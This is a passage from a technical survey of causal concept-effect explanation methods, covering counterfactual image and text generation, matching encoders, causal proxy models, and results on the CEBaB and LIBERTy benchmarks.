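| Objects | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
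| Objects | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Objects | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Objects | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 | 0.944 |

The decoder-only estimate is always within 0.061 of the true effect. The encoder-decoder estimate is about half the true effect in several rows and detects almost none of it in one, possibly because the code of a real image retains traces of the original concept, which keep the counterfactual too close to the original image.

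The conditional difference mostly describes the data. A classifier that recognised every bar's orientation and ignored its colour would have a conditional difference of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 in the first row, close to the reported 0.21.

The TCAV column gives a share of inputs, with a neutral value of 0.5, while the other columns give an average change in the class probability, with a neutral value of 0. The difference of 0.42 in the second row therefore doesn't measure how much TCAV overestimates the effect. The better criticism of TCAV is that its scores don't follow the effects. They were higher for the bars with the 90/10 split, where colour had no effect, than for the bars with the 98/2 split, where the effect was 0.47.

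In the coloured-digit images, each digit had a typical colour, and Goyal and colleagues varied how much individual images departed from it. The true effect of colour fell from 0.094 to 0.058 as the link between digit and colour loosened. The decoder-only estimate was always 0.002 or 0.003 too high, while the conditional difference ranged from 0.118 to 0.154. Estimates from a VAE with convolutional layers were 8–49% closer to the true effect than those from a simpler VAE.

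### Faces without a true reference

The remaining experiment used CelebA, with gender as the class and blond hair as the concept. The celebrities can't be rephotographed with different hair, so the true effect can't be measured for comparison. Goyal and colleagues instead generated a reference with StarGAN, an image generator known for changing hair colour realistically.

When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blond, the StarGAN reference was 0.523, the decoder-only estimate 0.585 and the encoder-decoder estimate 0.513. With a 60/40 split, the three values were 0.049, 0.057 and 0.050. The conditional difference was higher than all three in both cases, at 0.752 and 0.152.

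The encoder-decoder estimate was within 0.010 of the reference on all five splits, which is surprising given how far it fell short on the bars and the pasted objects. But the reference also subtracts the output on a generated image from the output on a real one, so the two may share errors. Both generators probably also learned from photographs in which blond hair is correlated with other features, such as make-up. Agreement between two generators is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a measured effect.

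### A perfect generator can copy the correlation

In all these experiments, the concept was correlated with the class. The VAE received the class label, so it held this confounder fixed. The VAE's success does not extend to unlabelled correlates of the concept, even with a better generator.

Suppose a decoder has learned the training images perfectly. For random codes, its images with concept value C and label L then have the same distribution as the real images with those labels. Within each class, the decoder-only estimate equals

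E[f(X) | C=1, L] − E[f(X) | C=0, L]

This is stratification by class, which needs no generator and should give the right answer for the bars if colour is random within each class. The published comparison omits this baseline, so it can't show how much the VAE improves on it.

In the running example, the concept c and the confounder u have a correlation of 0.8, and the classifier h = t responds only to the confounder. If a perfect generator receives c but not the confounder's label u, changing c from −1 to +1 moves the average of t from −0.8 to 0.8. The estimated effect is therefore 1.6, although the true effect is 0. If the generator also receives u and keeps it fixed, the estimate is 0.

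Starting from a real image doesn't necessarily help. Training pushes the latent code to be independent of the concept label, so the code may record only whether the confounder agrees with the concept. Flipping the concept then flips the confounder too. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a VAE may generate cars instead of bicycles, and they expect their method to reduce confounding but not remove it completely.

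### Stronger image editors

Most recent work replaces the VAE with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model produces a counterfactual. The model first runs the process backwards to find the noise that corresponds to the original image. A causal graph then determines which attributes the intervention changes. Finally, the model removes the noise again using the new attributes.

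The edit is often too weak, so users strengthen it with a technique called guidance. For an image x and a list of attributes a, guidance draws from

p(x) · p(a | x)^ω

where a larger weight ω makes the attributes more visible. The weight applies to the whole list. If the list contains "male", "smiling" and "young", and the user changes only "male", a large ω may also widen the smile and make the face look younger. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. It can occur even if the causal graph is correct and the training data are balanced, because it comes from the guidance.

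Their remedy gives each group of attributes its own weight:

p(x) · p(a₁ | x)^ω₁ · p(a₂ | x)^ω₂ · …

One can then use a high weight for the attributes that should change and a low one for those that should not. They report fewer unintended changes on photographs and medical images. The formula assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image. The method needs labels and a causal graph, and it can't protect an attribute missing from the list.

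Changing the concept enough can conflict with changing little else in the image. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, treat this as an adjustable trade-off between controlling the intended cause and preserving the identity of the person or object. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a model that lets users switch concepts on and off while preserving correlations among features. Preserving them makes the images more plausible but makes it harder to measure the effect of a single concept. If adding a necktie also adds a beard because the two often occur together, the change in the classifier's output combines the effects of both.

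An automatic check can catch some unwanted changes. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests vision-language models on images edited with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, for example by replacing seagulls with pigeons. A detector and a segmentation model outline the region where the change belongs. An edit passes if enough pixels change inside the outline and few change outside, after allowing for slight distortions of the whole picture. The check works for objects with clear borders, but it is not suited to edits of lighting or age. It would also miss a change of breed when the edit should only darken an animal's fur, because both changes fall inside the same outline.

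In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) change a property gradually instead of switching it. They increase the guidance strength from 1 to 15, record the classifier's output at each step, and average the absolute rate of change. This can reveal effects that comparing only the two endpoints would miss. In their example, an age classifier might predict a higher age as brown hair turns grey, then a lower one as it turns white, since some young people bleach their hair.

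They tested the method on classifiers for cats and dogs. One network learned from ordinary photographs, and the two others from photographs in which one species had dark fur and the other light fur. For one dog, they obtained these scores:

| Training data | Fur colour | Background brightness | Did darker fur change the predicted class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | Yes |
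| Dark dogs, light cats | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | Yes |

The scores clearly separate fur from background, but they barely separate the biased networks from the ordinary one. The changed predictions separate the networks better. All six scores, even the score of 0.00006, were statistically significant when compared with 10,000 random reorderings of the steps, so significance is little evidence of importance here.

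Some questions can be answered without a generator. Penzel and Denzler blended pictures of colourful patches into photographs of melanomas, because such patches are common in images of harmless moles. The patches scored 0.00531 in a ResNet18 trained on data with this correlation, compared with 0.00061 in one trained without patches. They also made the biased network classify melanomas as healthy. To study object orientation, Penzel and Denzler photographed toy animals on a turntable. Both methods make it clear what has changed. Users have to check generated edits by eye, because the editor sometimes fails, as Penzel and Denzler report.

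### Language-model counterfactuals and what to hold fixed

For text, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, let a language model do the rewriting:

1. Draw a causal graph of the concepts that influence the text.
2. Use the graph to find the confounders of the concept under study.
3. Ask the language model to change the concept and keep the confounders as they are.
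4. Run the classifier on the original and the rewritten text, and subtract the first output from the second.

One can generate several rewrites of the same text and average the results.

How to handle a mediator, a concept through which the studied concept acts, depends on the question. Gat and colleagues give the example of a classifier that estimates the probability of various diseases from a patient's message to a doctor. The patient describes a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their graph, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, and a bad cough can cause a sore throat. Loss of taste is therefore a confounder for the effect of the cough, and the sore throat is a mediator.

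| Effect to estimate | Loss of taste | Sore throat |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the cough | Keep fixed | Keep fixed |
| Total effect of the cough | Keep fixed | Allow to change |

When Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a weaker cough with the other two symptoms fixed, it rewrote only the sentences about the cough. To get the total effect, they told it that a cough could influence the sore throat. One rewrite left the sore throat painful, and another made it slight. Both outcomes are possible, but their frequencies should match how often a weaker cough relieves the throat in reality, and a language model may not have learned that frequency.

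The error can be substantial. Suppose the classifier gives a disease a probability of 0.8 for the original message, 0.6 if only the cough is weaker, and 0.3 if the sore throat is milder too. The direct effect is −0.2. If a weaker cough relieves the throat in 30% of patients, the total effect is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.29

If a language model softened the sore throat in half of its rewrites, the estimate would be −0.35 instead. Gat and colleagues suggest reweighting the rewrites by the correct probability, which requires knowing that probability.

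*Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) applies a similar approach to images. A vision-language model proposes the causal graph, the method propagates the effects of an intervention through it, and Stable Diffusion XL edits each affected concept. The evaluation covers only a few generated sample images, which demonstrate the idea but don't establish that the graphs or the sizes of the changes are right.

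Rewrites can also change too much. In an example from Gat and colleagues' dataset, GPT-4 first rewrote a tweet to sound like a teenage girl and then changed the writer's job to farmer. The second rewrite moved the scene to the fields, but it also replaced "OMG" with "Gosh" and "stepmom" with "ma". The difference in a stance classifier's output between the two versions would combine the effect of the job with that of sounding less like a teenager, and would also depend on GPT-4's stereotype of a farmer.

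Only someone who created the original text can change one concept and hold everything else exactly fixed. Toker and colleagues generate each document with a deterministic language model from recorded concept values, a template and a persona for the writer, so they can produce the counterfactual from the same template and persona. Existing reviews and medical records come without this information, so their counterfactuals are approximate.

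### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Gat and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer counterfactuals. They call an explanation method order-faithful if, on average, it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true causal effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. Methods that use only the inputs, the classifier's outputs and the observed concept values lack this guarantee, because adding a hidden confounder can reverse the order of the effects without changing any of those data.

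The first half of the theorem depends on how it defines an approximate counterfactual x̃:

f(x̃) = f(true counterfactual) + ε,  with E[ε] = 0

The theorem requires the errors to average to zero, in which case the estimate is unbiased by definition and averaging K rewrites reduces its variance. But a generator that copies a correlation makes errors in a consistent direction. In the running example, its estimate for h = t would settle at 1.6 instead of 0, however many counterfactuals it produced. The theorem does not show that a given language model produces counterfactuals that meet the requirement.

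### Matching on learned representations

Generating a text for every explanation is slow, so Gat and colleagues also propose matching, which replaces the generator with a set of candidate texts whose concept values are known. To estimate the effect of changing service from negative to positive in a restaurant review, the method finds the most similar candidate with positive service and compares the classifier's outputs on the two reviews.

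The result depends on what counts as similar. Choosing a candidate at random gives the plain conditional difference on average. Choosing one with the same values for the other labelled concepts amounts to stratifying by those concepts. Propensity matching, another standard method, pairs examples for which a model predicts the same probability of having the concept. It is poorly suited to text because the text usually reveals the concept, so the probabilities for the original and the candidates are close to 0 and 1. The best match may then be a review that expresses the concept unclearly.

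Gat and colleagues train a language encoder φ to judge similarity. It represents each text as a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. For each training text, they collect four sets of examples:

| Set | Example for changing service to positive |
|---|---|
| Original text | "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." |
| Counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." |
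| Valid matches | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." |
| Edits of the wrong concept | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." |
| Invalid matches | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

ChatGPT writes the counterfactuals and the wrong edits. Small classifiers predict the concepts in each text. Their predictions are used to sort the real reviews into valid and invalid matches and to filter out counterfactuals that change a concept that should stay fixed.

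Training should place the original closest to its counterfactuals, then to the valid matches, the wrong edits and the invalid matches. For a preferred set A and a less preferred set B, the loss is

−log [ Σ_A exp(s/τ) / (Σ_A exp(s/τ) + Σ_B exp(s/τ)) ]

where s is the similarity to the original text and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar values. The loss is near zero when the members of A are much more similar to the original than those of B. Four sets form six pairs, and the total loss has a term for each. The wrong edits matter because they share most of their words with the original. Without them in training, the encoder preferred wrong edits to valid matches when both were among the candidates.

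Once the encoder is trained, matching doesn't require a language model to generate texts, and the same matches can be used to explain any classifier. Matching is meant to hold the confounders fixed, and the encoder may also favour texts of similar style or length, but everything else can change. In the example, the valid match has pizza instead of lobster and doesn't mention a waiter, so the classifier may respond to these differences as well as to the change in the concept.

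Such differences cancel out over many matches if they are random, but strong correlations leave few good candidates. In the running example, an input with neither the concept nor the confounder needs a match that has the concept but not the confounder, and only 10% of the inputs with the concept qualify. Averaging over more matches therefore soon brings in poor ones. When Gat and colleagues explained one sentiment classifier, the error fell until they averaged about 20 matches, then rose, and at 100 it was as high as with a single match. If no candidate has the required combination, the positivity condition fails, but a search will still return the nearest text without warning that it is unsuitable.

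### Causal proxy models

A causal proxy model uses counterfactuals only during training. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) train a second network P to imitate a classifier N on ordinary texts and to predict what N would output if one concept changed. To create the training pairs, either people edit a review to change one concept while trying to leave the rest alone, or a program matches the review with another real one that has the desired value for that concept and the same values for the other labelled concepts.

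The first version of the proxy receives the requested change as an extra input. Each possible change, such as "service becomes positive", has its own marker m, which the method appends to the text. For a text x and its approximate counterfactual x̃, training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

```
imitation:      difference between P(x) and N(x)
counterfactual: difference between P(x with marker m) and N(x̃)
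```

The classifier N stays frozen. To explain a new prediction, one appends the marker to the text and compares the proxy's output with the classifier's original output. This step requires no counterfactual text.

The second version assigns part of the network's hidden activations to each concept. To change service to positive, the method runs the proxy on any review with positive service, copies the activations assigned to service, and inserts them while the proxy processes the original review. The training target is again N(x̃). Since these activations are the only source of information about the change, the proxy has to store what matters about service in them. If they also encoded the opinion of the food from the other review, the prediction would usually be wrong, because x̃ keeps the original opinion of the food. Training discourages this most strongly when the two reviews differ in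 every other concept, which Wu and colleagues regard as ideal but do not require.

In both versions, the training pairs determine which variables are held fixed, rather than an explicit list. With human edits, the proxy learns the effect of changing one concept while most of the wording stays the same. With sampled reviews, the other labelled concepts stay the same, but the restaurant, the dishes and the writer can all change. Because many different reviews can serve as the counterfactual, the proxy learns roughly their average effect on the classifier. Random differences in style then cancel, much as they do when averaging several matches. But if reviews describing good service also tend to be longer, the proxy's estimate of the effect of service includes the effect of length.

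The proxy P has its own weights, so it can also fail to imitate N, especially on texts unlike those in training, and its errors then look like effects of the concept on N. A new classifier needs a new proxy, whereas a generated or matched text works for any classifier. Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy in place of the classifier, since its ordinary predictions are about as accurate. The explanation then concerns the network in use, and intervening on its hidden activations shows exactly how its output changes. Whether those activations represent service alone still depends on the training pairs.

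## Benchmarks with known concept effects

To test whether an explanation method identifies what drives a classifier, researchers need pairs of inputs that differ because one concept changed. They run the classifier on both versions and compare the difference in outputs with the method's estimate, which is made without seeing the second version. Two text benchmarks, CEBaB (2022) and LIBERTy (2026), support this comparison for many methods.

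### Error distance and order-faithfulness

Let e = f(x′) − f(x) be the individual causal concept effect for an input x and its counterfactual x′. Because the classifier f gives a probability for each class, e contains one number per class. An explanation method supplies an estimate m of the same form, and the benchmarks use three distances between the two:

```
L2 distance     = ‖e − m‖
cosine distance = 1 − (e · m) / (‖e‖ ‖m‖)
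norm difference = | ‖e‖ − ‖m‖ |
```

The cosine distance depends only on the direction of the effect, the norm difference only on its size, and the L2 distance on both. CEBaB's developers report the three measures separately. Toker and colleagues average them into a single error distance, where 0 is perfect.

Many methods produce scores on an arbitrary scale, so Toker and colleagues also turned Gat and colleagues' condition of order-faithfulness into a measure. For two concept changes to the same input, with true effects e₁ and e₂ and estimates m₁ and m₂, order-faithfulness is the share of classes for which

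sign(e₁ − e₂) = sign(m₁ − m₂)

averaged over all pairs of changes and all inputs. A perfect method scores 1, and a random ordering scores 0.5 if there are no ties.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a classifier decides whether to hire or reject an applicant, and three changes to a CV have the following effects on the probability of "hire":

| | Better education | More experience | Higher age | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
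|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.05 | – | – |
| Method A | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Method B | +0.20 | +0.22 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Method C | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Method A doubles every effect but keeps the order. Method B has half of Method A's error but wrongly ranks experience above education. Method C has the largest error because it gets the sign of the smallest effect wrong, and opposite directions have the maximum cosine distance of 2 however small the effect is. A user who wants to know whether age helps or harms applicants would care about that mistake, but order-faithfulness does not measure it.

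### CEBaB and its naive baseline

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote each review to change one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else the same. An aspect can be positive, negative or, if the review doesn't reveal it, unknown. For each of the resulting 15,089 texts, five workers labelled the aspects and five gave a rating of one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

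Despite this agreement, an edit may have changed something else too. One review described the place as essentially a hotel restaurant. To make the review negative about noise, a worker replaced "a HOTEL restaurant" with "an extremely loud restaurant", which also removed the mention of the hotel. The rating fell from three stars to one.

Abraham and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the stars, using only one text from each group of related edits so that the classifiers couldn't learn the effects by comparing versions. Changing the opinion of the food from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average. The effects of service, ambiance and noise were 1.42, 1.27 and 0.75. Human ratings rose by 1.84, 0.98, 0.93 and 0.72 for food, service, ambiance and noise respectively, so BERT reproduced the order but exaggerated the effects of service and ambiance.

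They then compared seven ways of estimating the effects for individual reviews:

| Method | Estimate | Uses the new value of the aspect? | Holds other aspects fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | Output on another real review minus output on the original | Yes | Yes, by predicted labels |
| Conditional difference | Difference between average outputs | Yes | No |
| S-Learner | Change in a regression from aspect labels to outputs | Yes | Yes, by predicted labels |
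| TCAV | Directional derivative for each class | No | No |
| ConceptSHAP | Share of the prediction credited to each concept | No | No |
| INLP | Change after linear erasure | No | No |
| CausaLM | Change after adversarial removal | No | Only the most correlated one |

The naive baseline had the best overall results for BERT. INLP equalled it on cosine distance, and S-Learner was the only other method to match the best score on any measure. The lowest errors among these methods were 0.74 for L2 distance, 0.59 for cosine distance and 0.44 for norm difference. A cosine distance of 0.59 means an average similarity of only 0.41, so even the best estimates often pointed in the wrong direction.

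The baseline is a form of matching on the labelled concepts, so it corrects for the confounders that the dataset records, unlike the conditional difference and TCAV.

The comparison also disadvantages methods that don't use the new value of the aspect. When a review doesn't mention the food, adding praise raises the human rating by 1.02 stars on average and adding a complaint lowers it by 1.37. TCAV gives the same estimate for both edits, so it can't have the right direction for both. INLP and CausaLM estimate the effect of removing a concept, which suits only the edits that end in "unknown". Their poor results on the other edits are a limitation for a user who wants to know the effects of those edits, but they don't show that the methods fail to estimate the effect of removal.

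Abraham and colleagues suggest that a close connection to the original classifier may help. INLP, which intervenes on that classifier, did better than CausaLM, which trains a new one. This fits the problem with retraining described in the section on adversarial training, although INLP and CausaLM also differ in other ways.

### Later results on CEBaB

Unlike the seven methods, causal proxy models learn from CEBaB's counterfactual texts. Wu and colleagues compared them with GPT-3, which generated its own counterfactuals from example pairs in its prompt. The pairs came from human edits or sampled reviews. The table gives the errors for an LSTM, an older type of text classifier, and includes the proxy that assigns hidden activations to each concept.

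| Counterfactuals used | Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best earlier result | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Sampled reviews | GPT-3 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Sampled reviews | Proxy | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Human edits | S-Learner | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Human edits | GPT-3 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Human edits | Proxy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

For BERT, human edits reduced the L2 distance of both types of proxy to 0.45, from an earlier best of 0.74. Across the four classifiers, GPT-3 generally did slightly worse than the better proxy with human edits and clearly worse with sampled reviews.

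S-Learner hardly improved when given the same counterfactuals, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the proxies' training objective matters more than the extra data. But S-Learner uses only the aspect labels, so it cannot learn how crowdworkers edit a text, while the proxies and GPT-3 can. Because the reference effects also come from crowdworkers' edits, some of the improvement from using human edits instead of sampled reviews may come from imitating the editors.

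The proxies' explanations are also more accurate for the proxies themselves than for the classifiers they imitate. With human edits, the L2 distance for the LSTM's proxy fell from 0.54 to 0.42 when measured against the proxy's own output instead of the LSTM's. Part of the error therefore seems to come from imperfect imitation, which strengthens the case for deploying the proxy itself.

Gat and colleagues tested all 24 possible changes to the four aspects on five classifiers, two of them large language models. Counterfactuals from a language model gave the best explanations, and their trained matching encoder beat the other matching methods, including the naive baseline. They found similar patterns on a second dataset, about the stance of tweets. GPT-4 wrote the reference counterfactuals for that dataset, so it provides little independent evidence for language-model editors.

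Changing the representation instead of the text can also work on CEBaB. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) reports that average effects from counterfactual representations agree well with those from the human edits. It compares individual effects only by magnitude, so an effect of the right size but the wrong sign would look correct.

### How LIBERTy produces its pairs

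Toker and colleagues object that human edits only approximate what a text would have been if a concept had been different. Their benchmark avoids the editors. An explicit causal model determines the concepts, and GPT-4o then writes the text. One equation in their model of nurses' working lives assigns a department:

department = round(0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + noise)

The result is limited to the range from 0 (family practice) to 3 (emergency). Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and race is 0 for an African American nurse. Suppose the noise for an African American male nurse is 0.7. His value is 1.6, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. Changing his gender while keeping the noise the same gives 1.1, which rounds to 1, so the counterfactual nurse works in intensive care. Toker and colleagues give an example in which a change of gender also moves a nurse between these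 two departments.

GPT-4o generates both versions from the same template and persona. It always chooses the most probable next word, because random choices could produce an unrelated story for the second version. Without the templates and personas, always choosing the most probable word would make the texts repetitive.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interviews with nurses | No, verbal or physical violence | 7, such as gender, seniority and department | 1,317 |
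| Disease detection | Posts on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis, influenza | 7 symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statements | Three levels of quality | 8, such as race, education and volunteering | 998 |

The texts average more than 300 words. Thirteen annotators checked a sample and found 94.2% of the intended concept values in it, but only 84.7% in the CV data. They rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility.

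Toker and colleagues explained five classifiers. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on 1,500 texts per dataset, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. They gave the explanation methods another 500 texts, without counterfactuals.

### Results for individual predictions

Each cell in this table gives the error distance and then the order-faithfulness, averaged over the classifiers. The matching methods differ in how they measure the similarity of two texts, and each averages three matches.

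| Method | CV | Disease | Violence | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.74 |
| Matching, concept probabilities | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.73 | 0.44 / 0.69 |
| Matching, concept values | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.41 / 0.71 | 0.45 / 0.69 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.65 |
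| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.50 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| LEACE | – | 0.65 / 0.46 | – | 0.65 / 0.46 |

The best method uses a DeBERTa encoder that Toker and colleagues trained to predict the class label. For a given text, it finds the most similar texts that have the new concept value. It consistently does better than the other methods across the datasets, but still gets about a quarter of the orderings wrong. Matching on concept values, which is essentially CEBaB's naive baseline, again does better than more elaborate methods.

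On average, generated counterfactuals order the effects no better than chance. Their order-faithfulness for Llama-3.1 on the disease data was only 0.10, which lowers the average a lot and is worse than random ordering would produce. Ties may be one reason, since a pair counts as wrong if the estimates are equal but the true effects are not. Without Llama-3.1, the average is about 0.54, still far below that of any matching method.

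LEACE was tested only on the disease data and the three fine-tuned classifiers. On those cases, the fine-tuned encoder scored 0.29 and 0.79 and generated counterfactuals scored 0.59 and 0.47, so LEACE's ordering was about as poor as that of the generated texts. Toker and colleagues chose the disease data because a symptom can be absent, and they treat erasing the concept as making the symptom absent. But LEACE moves every activation to the same average value along the concept direction. That value differs from the activation of a patient without the symptom, and differs even more from that of a patient who has just acquired it.

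### Results for rankings of concepts

Users often want a single ranking of concepts for a whole classifier. Toker and colleagues obtain the true ranking by averaging each change's effect over the texts, adding up the absolute values over the classes, and averaging over all changes to the concept. Order-faithfulness is the share of concept pairs that a method puts in the right order. They also tested ConceptSHAP on this global ranking, with CAVs as the concept directions. ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a classifier's accuracy among concepts, according to how much each one adds to every possible combination of the others.

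ConceptSHAP needs access to the activations, so the table includes only the three fine-tuned classifiers for every method.

| Method | Violence | Disease | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Matching, concept probabilities | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| LEACE | – | 0.62 | – |
| ConceptSHAP with CAVs | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

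A random ranking of seven concepts scores 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for one classifier. ConceptSHAP's results are therefore no better than guessing. They don't show how well TCAV would do, because a concept's contribution to accuracy differs from its effect on the output, and the benchmark doesn't test the ordinary TCAV score.

A method can score well on average and still make an important error. For GPT-4o's assessment of CVs, the three concepts with the largest true effects were work experience, education and race. The fine-tuned encoder's top three included age instead of race, and the top three from generated counterfactuals included socioeconomic background instead. An auditor using either method to look for racial bias would have missed it.

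The pairs can also be used to measure a classifier's sensitivity without any explanation method. Toker and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o often reacted less to demographic concepts than the fine-tuned classifiers did, which they attribute to training meant to reduce bias. Neither model had a chance to learn the invented relationships in the data, which could also explain the weaker reactions. One exception was race in the nurse interviews, where GPT-4o reacted more strongly than any other classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.724, compared with 0.484 for the true effect on the label.

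### Why generated counterfactuals lead on one benchmark and trail on the other

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each benchmark obtains its references. On CEBaB, a person makes a small edit to a short review, and a language model given the same task makes a similar edit. Agreement between the two shows that the model edits as people do. On LIBERTy, a counterfactual must follow the equations, which the editing model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, has no access to.

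The benchmarks also measure different effects. CEBaB's crowdworkers had to edit one concept and keep everything else the same, so its reference effects are closer to the direct effect of a concept, while LIBERTy measures the total effect. In the nurse example, an edit that changed only the gender would be correct by CEBaB's standard but wrong by LIBERTy's, because in LIBERTy's counterfactual the nurse also moves to intensive care.

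Telling the editor about the causal graph, which shows which concepts can change but not how often or how far, did not close the gap. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CV data, using the three fine-tuned classifiers. They chose one that names the confounders to keep fixed and the mediators that may change, and they describe it as the best. But it scored 0.57 and 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.54 and 0.58 of a prompt that lists all the concepts and mentions that some may need adjusting. The fine-tuned encoder did much better than both, scoring 0.28 and 0.79 on the same cases.

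Matching has two further advantages on LIBERTy. The candidate texts come from the same causal model and the same writer, GPT-4o, as the references, so they reflect the right frequencies and style. Averaging three matches also reduces noise, and Gat and colleagues found that averaging improved generated counterfactuals as well. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain with several rewrites from a newer model, though better writing alone would not reveal the causal model's equations.

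### Similarity between the encoder and the classifier

The best-performing encoder is a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the label, and one of the explained classifiers is another DeBERTa model fine-tuned for the same task. The next table shows how the result depends on the classifier, with error distance and order-faithfulness averaged over the datasets.

| Explained classifier | Matching, fine-tuned encoder | Matching, concept probabilities |
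|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.16 / 0.88 | 0.34 / 0.78 |
| T5 | 0.27 / 0.80 | 0.38 / 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.39 / 0.75 | 0.47 / 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.41 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.68 |

The encoder's lead in order-faithfulness shrinks from 0.10 for DeBERTa to 0.02 for GPT-4o. Much of its success seems to come from having learned the same task in a similar way to the classifier. It still leads for all five models, so this similarity is probably not the whole explanation. But the average of 0.34 and 0.74 is too optimistic for someone auditing a large language model from outside.

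Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task produces more meaningful neighbourhoods of texts. The same training could also bias the estimates. An encoder that kept only the predicted label would choose matches with the same prediction as the original, and every estimated effect would shrink towards zero. DeBERTa's scores are too good for this to have happened on a large scale, so its embeddings probably retain much more than the label. An encoder trained for longer, or on an easier task, might retain less.

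### What LIBERTy's data leave out

GPT-4o wrote every text, and people may express the same concepts differently. Toker and colleagues argue that the invented causal models need not match reality, because an explanation only has to describe the classifier. This justifies the reference effects, which are exact for the texts in the benchmark, but the methods could still rank differently on real medical records or job applications.

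The reference effect also includes any incidental changes that GPT-4o makes. In the printed example, the interviewer greets the nurse as "James" in the original interview, but the counterfactual interview leaves out the name. By the benchmark's definition, this omission is part of the effect of gender, even if a user would consider it accidental.

For confounding, LIBERTy's most important omission is hidden context, meaning anything unrecorded that influences both a concept and the rest of the input, like the greenish light in the bird photographs. Each concept in LIBERTy depends on other recorded concepts and its own independent noise, and the templates and personas are drawn separately. Matching on the recorded concepts is therefore a sound correction by design, and the benchmark can't show how badly matching would fail if there were hidden context.

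### Missing comparisons

No published test appears to compare two-stage regression with the other corrections on known concept effects. Bahadori and Heckerman suggest combining it with TCAV, but neither CEBaB nor LIBERTy includes the combination. The existing benchmarks would not suit two-stage regression well. It assumes that the label influences the concepts, but in CEBaB a concept such as food influences the label, which is the rating. Only LIBERTy's disease data have the required direction, from disease to symptoms. But these data cover only three diseases, so the class averages of the seven symptoms can vary in at most two independent ways, and the corrected symptoms would be hard to tell apart. The data also contain no hidden context for the method to remove.

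Both benchmarks also omit orthogonalised concept directions. The tests described earlier did not compare these directions with measured concept effects. LIBERTy would allow a direct test, because the activations of its three fine-tuned classifiers are accessible and its texts have labels for every concept.

No image benchmark seems to compare this range of methods on known effects. The closest, by Goyal and colleagues, covers TCAV and the conditional difference but not two-stage regression, signal directions, linear erasure or matching. Most of the evidence for corrected concept directions comes from images, while the broad comparisons use text, so the published scores cannot show how the two groups of methods compare.

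## Computing cost and the choice of method

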